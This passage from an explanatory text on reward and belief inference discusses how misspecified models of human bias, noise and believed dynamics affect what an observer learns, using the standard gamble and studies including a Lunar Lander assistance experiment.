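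The standard gamble shows how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose the observer thinks the agent believes the success probability is 0.2. Adding 800 to the payoff for winning and subtracting 200 from the payoff for losing leaves the average unchanged, because 0.2 × 800 = 0.8 × 200. A risk-neutral agent would behave the same way with either set of payoffs, so the observer can't rule out the altered ones. But if the probability is really 0.21, the change adds 0.21 × 800 − 0.79 × 200 = 10 to the average. This raises the gamble's value from −7.9 to 2.1, which is better than playing safe. For a smaller error in the probability, a larger change to the payoffs has the same effect.

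This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions may soften it. If the observer knows that winning is worth 0, the altered payoffs above are impossible. If the agent then acts on a probability of 0.21 while the observer assumes 0.2, the observer's estimate of the value of a loss will be only slightly wrong, at −9.9 instead of −10. The observer also knew the payoff for winning in the earlier example, but that didn't help because the person's belief was far from the truth.

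Misjudging how randomly the agent chooses does much less harm. Skalse and Abate show that in two standard models of noisy behavior, the inferred ranking of policies is correct even if the assumed amount of noise is wrong.

### When a bias makes behavior more informative

Chan and colleagues tested how much the assumed model of behavior matters when the person is biased. They simulated people with various biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions, and computed how much probability an ideal observer would give to the true reward. An observer who wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random noise could do worse than one who ignored the behavior. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

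They also found that an observer who knows the bias can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. With 30 observed steps, optimism at ω = 3.16 was the most informative bias, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1. Because n was below 1, the simulated people with this second bias underestimated how reliably their actions worked.

A rational agent may behave the same way under many different rewards, so an observer learns little about its reward from watching it. In the standard gamble, a risk-neutral agent with correct beliefs plays safe whether the loss is 10 or 3, since the gamble averages −8 or −2.4. An agent with n = 0.1 plans with a success probability of 0.47. It also plays safe when the loss is 10, but gambles when the loss is 3, so an observer can tell the two cases apart from its choice. The observer must know the bias to benefit from this. Chan and colleagues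 tested these two biases only on simulated people in small environments.

### Inferring beliefs when the rewards are known

According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer can't learn both a person's rewards and how the person plans by looking for the simplest joint explanation of a single set of behavior. Reddy and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with tasks whose rewards they know. Their method assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q comes from the fixed-dynamics backup but with the dynamics the person believes in replacing the real ones. It then looks for the believed dynamics that make the observed actions most probable.

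A single task isn't enough to distinguish a false belief about control from a taste for risk. If the person is always trying to reach the same target, a belief that every action leads straight to it can explain anything they do. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain what the person does in all of them. Swapping the payoffs of the standard gamble serves the same purpose.

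Reddy and colleagues also tried their method on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred what result a player expected from an action and chose the action that would come closest to producing it. With its help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

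This shows that the inferred dynamics were useful, but not that the players believed them. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may have made it easier to control regardless of what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. In that case, the method recovers the planning dynamics q, which can differ from the model p̂ that the person believes.

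The method also assumes that people are risk-neutral, which matters little in Lunar Lander because its physics are deterministic. In the standard gamble, an agent with correct beliefs and η = 1 scores the risky action at −1.61. A method that assumed risk neutrality would infer from this score that the agent believes the probability of success is 0.84. If all the payoffs were divided by ten, the method would infer a belief of 0.30 for the same agent. A fixed belief about the odds wouldn't change with the stakes, so a shift like this suggests either a taste for risk or optimism that grows with the reward. Asking the agent for a forecast can distinguish the two.
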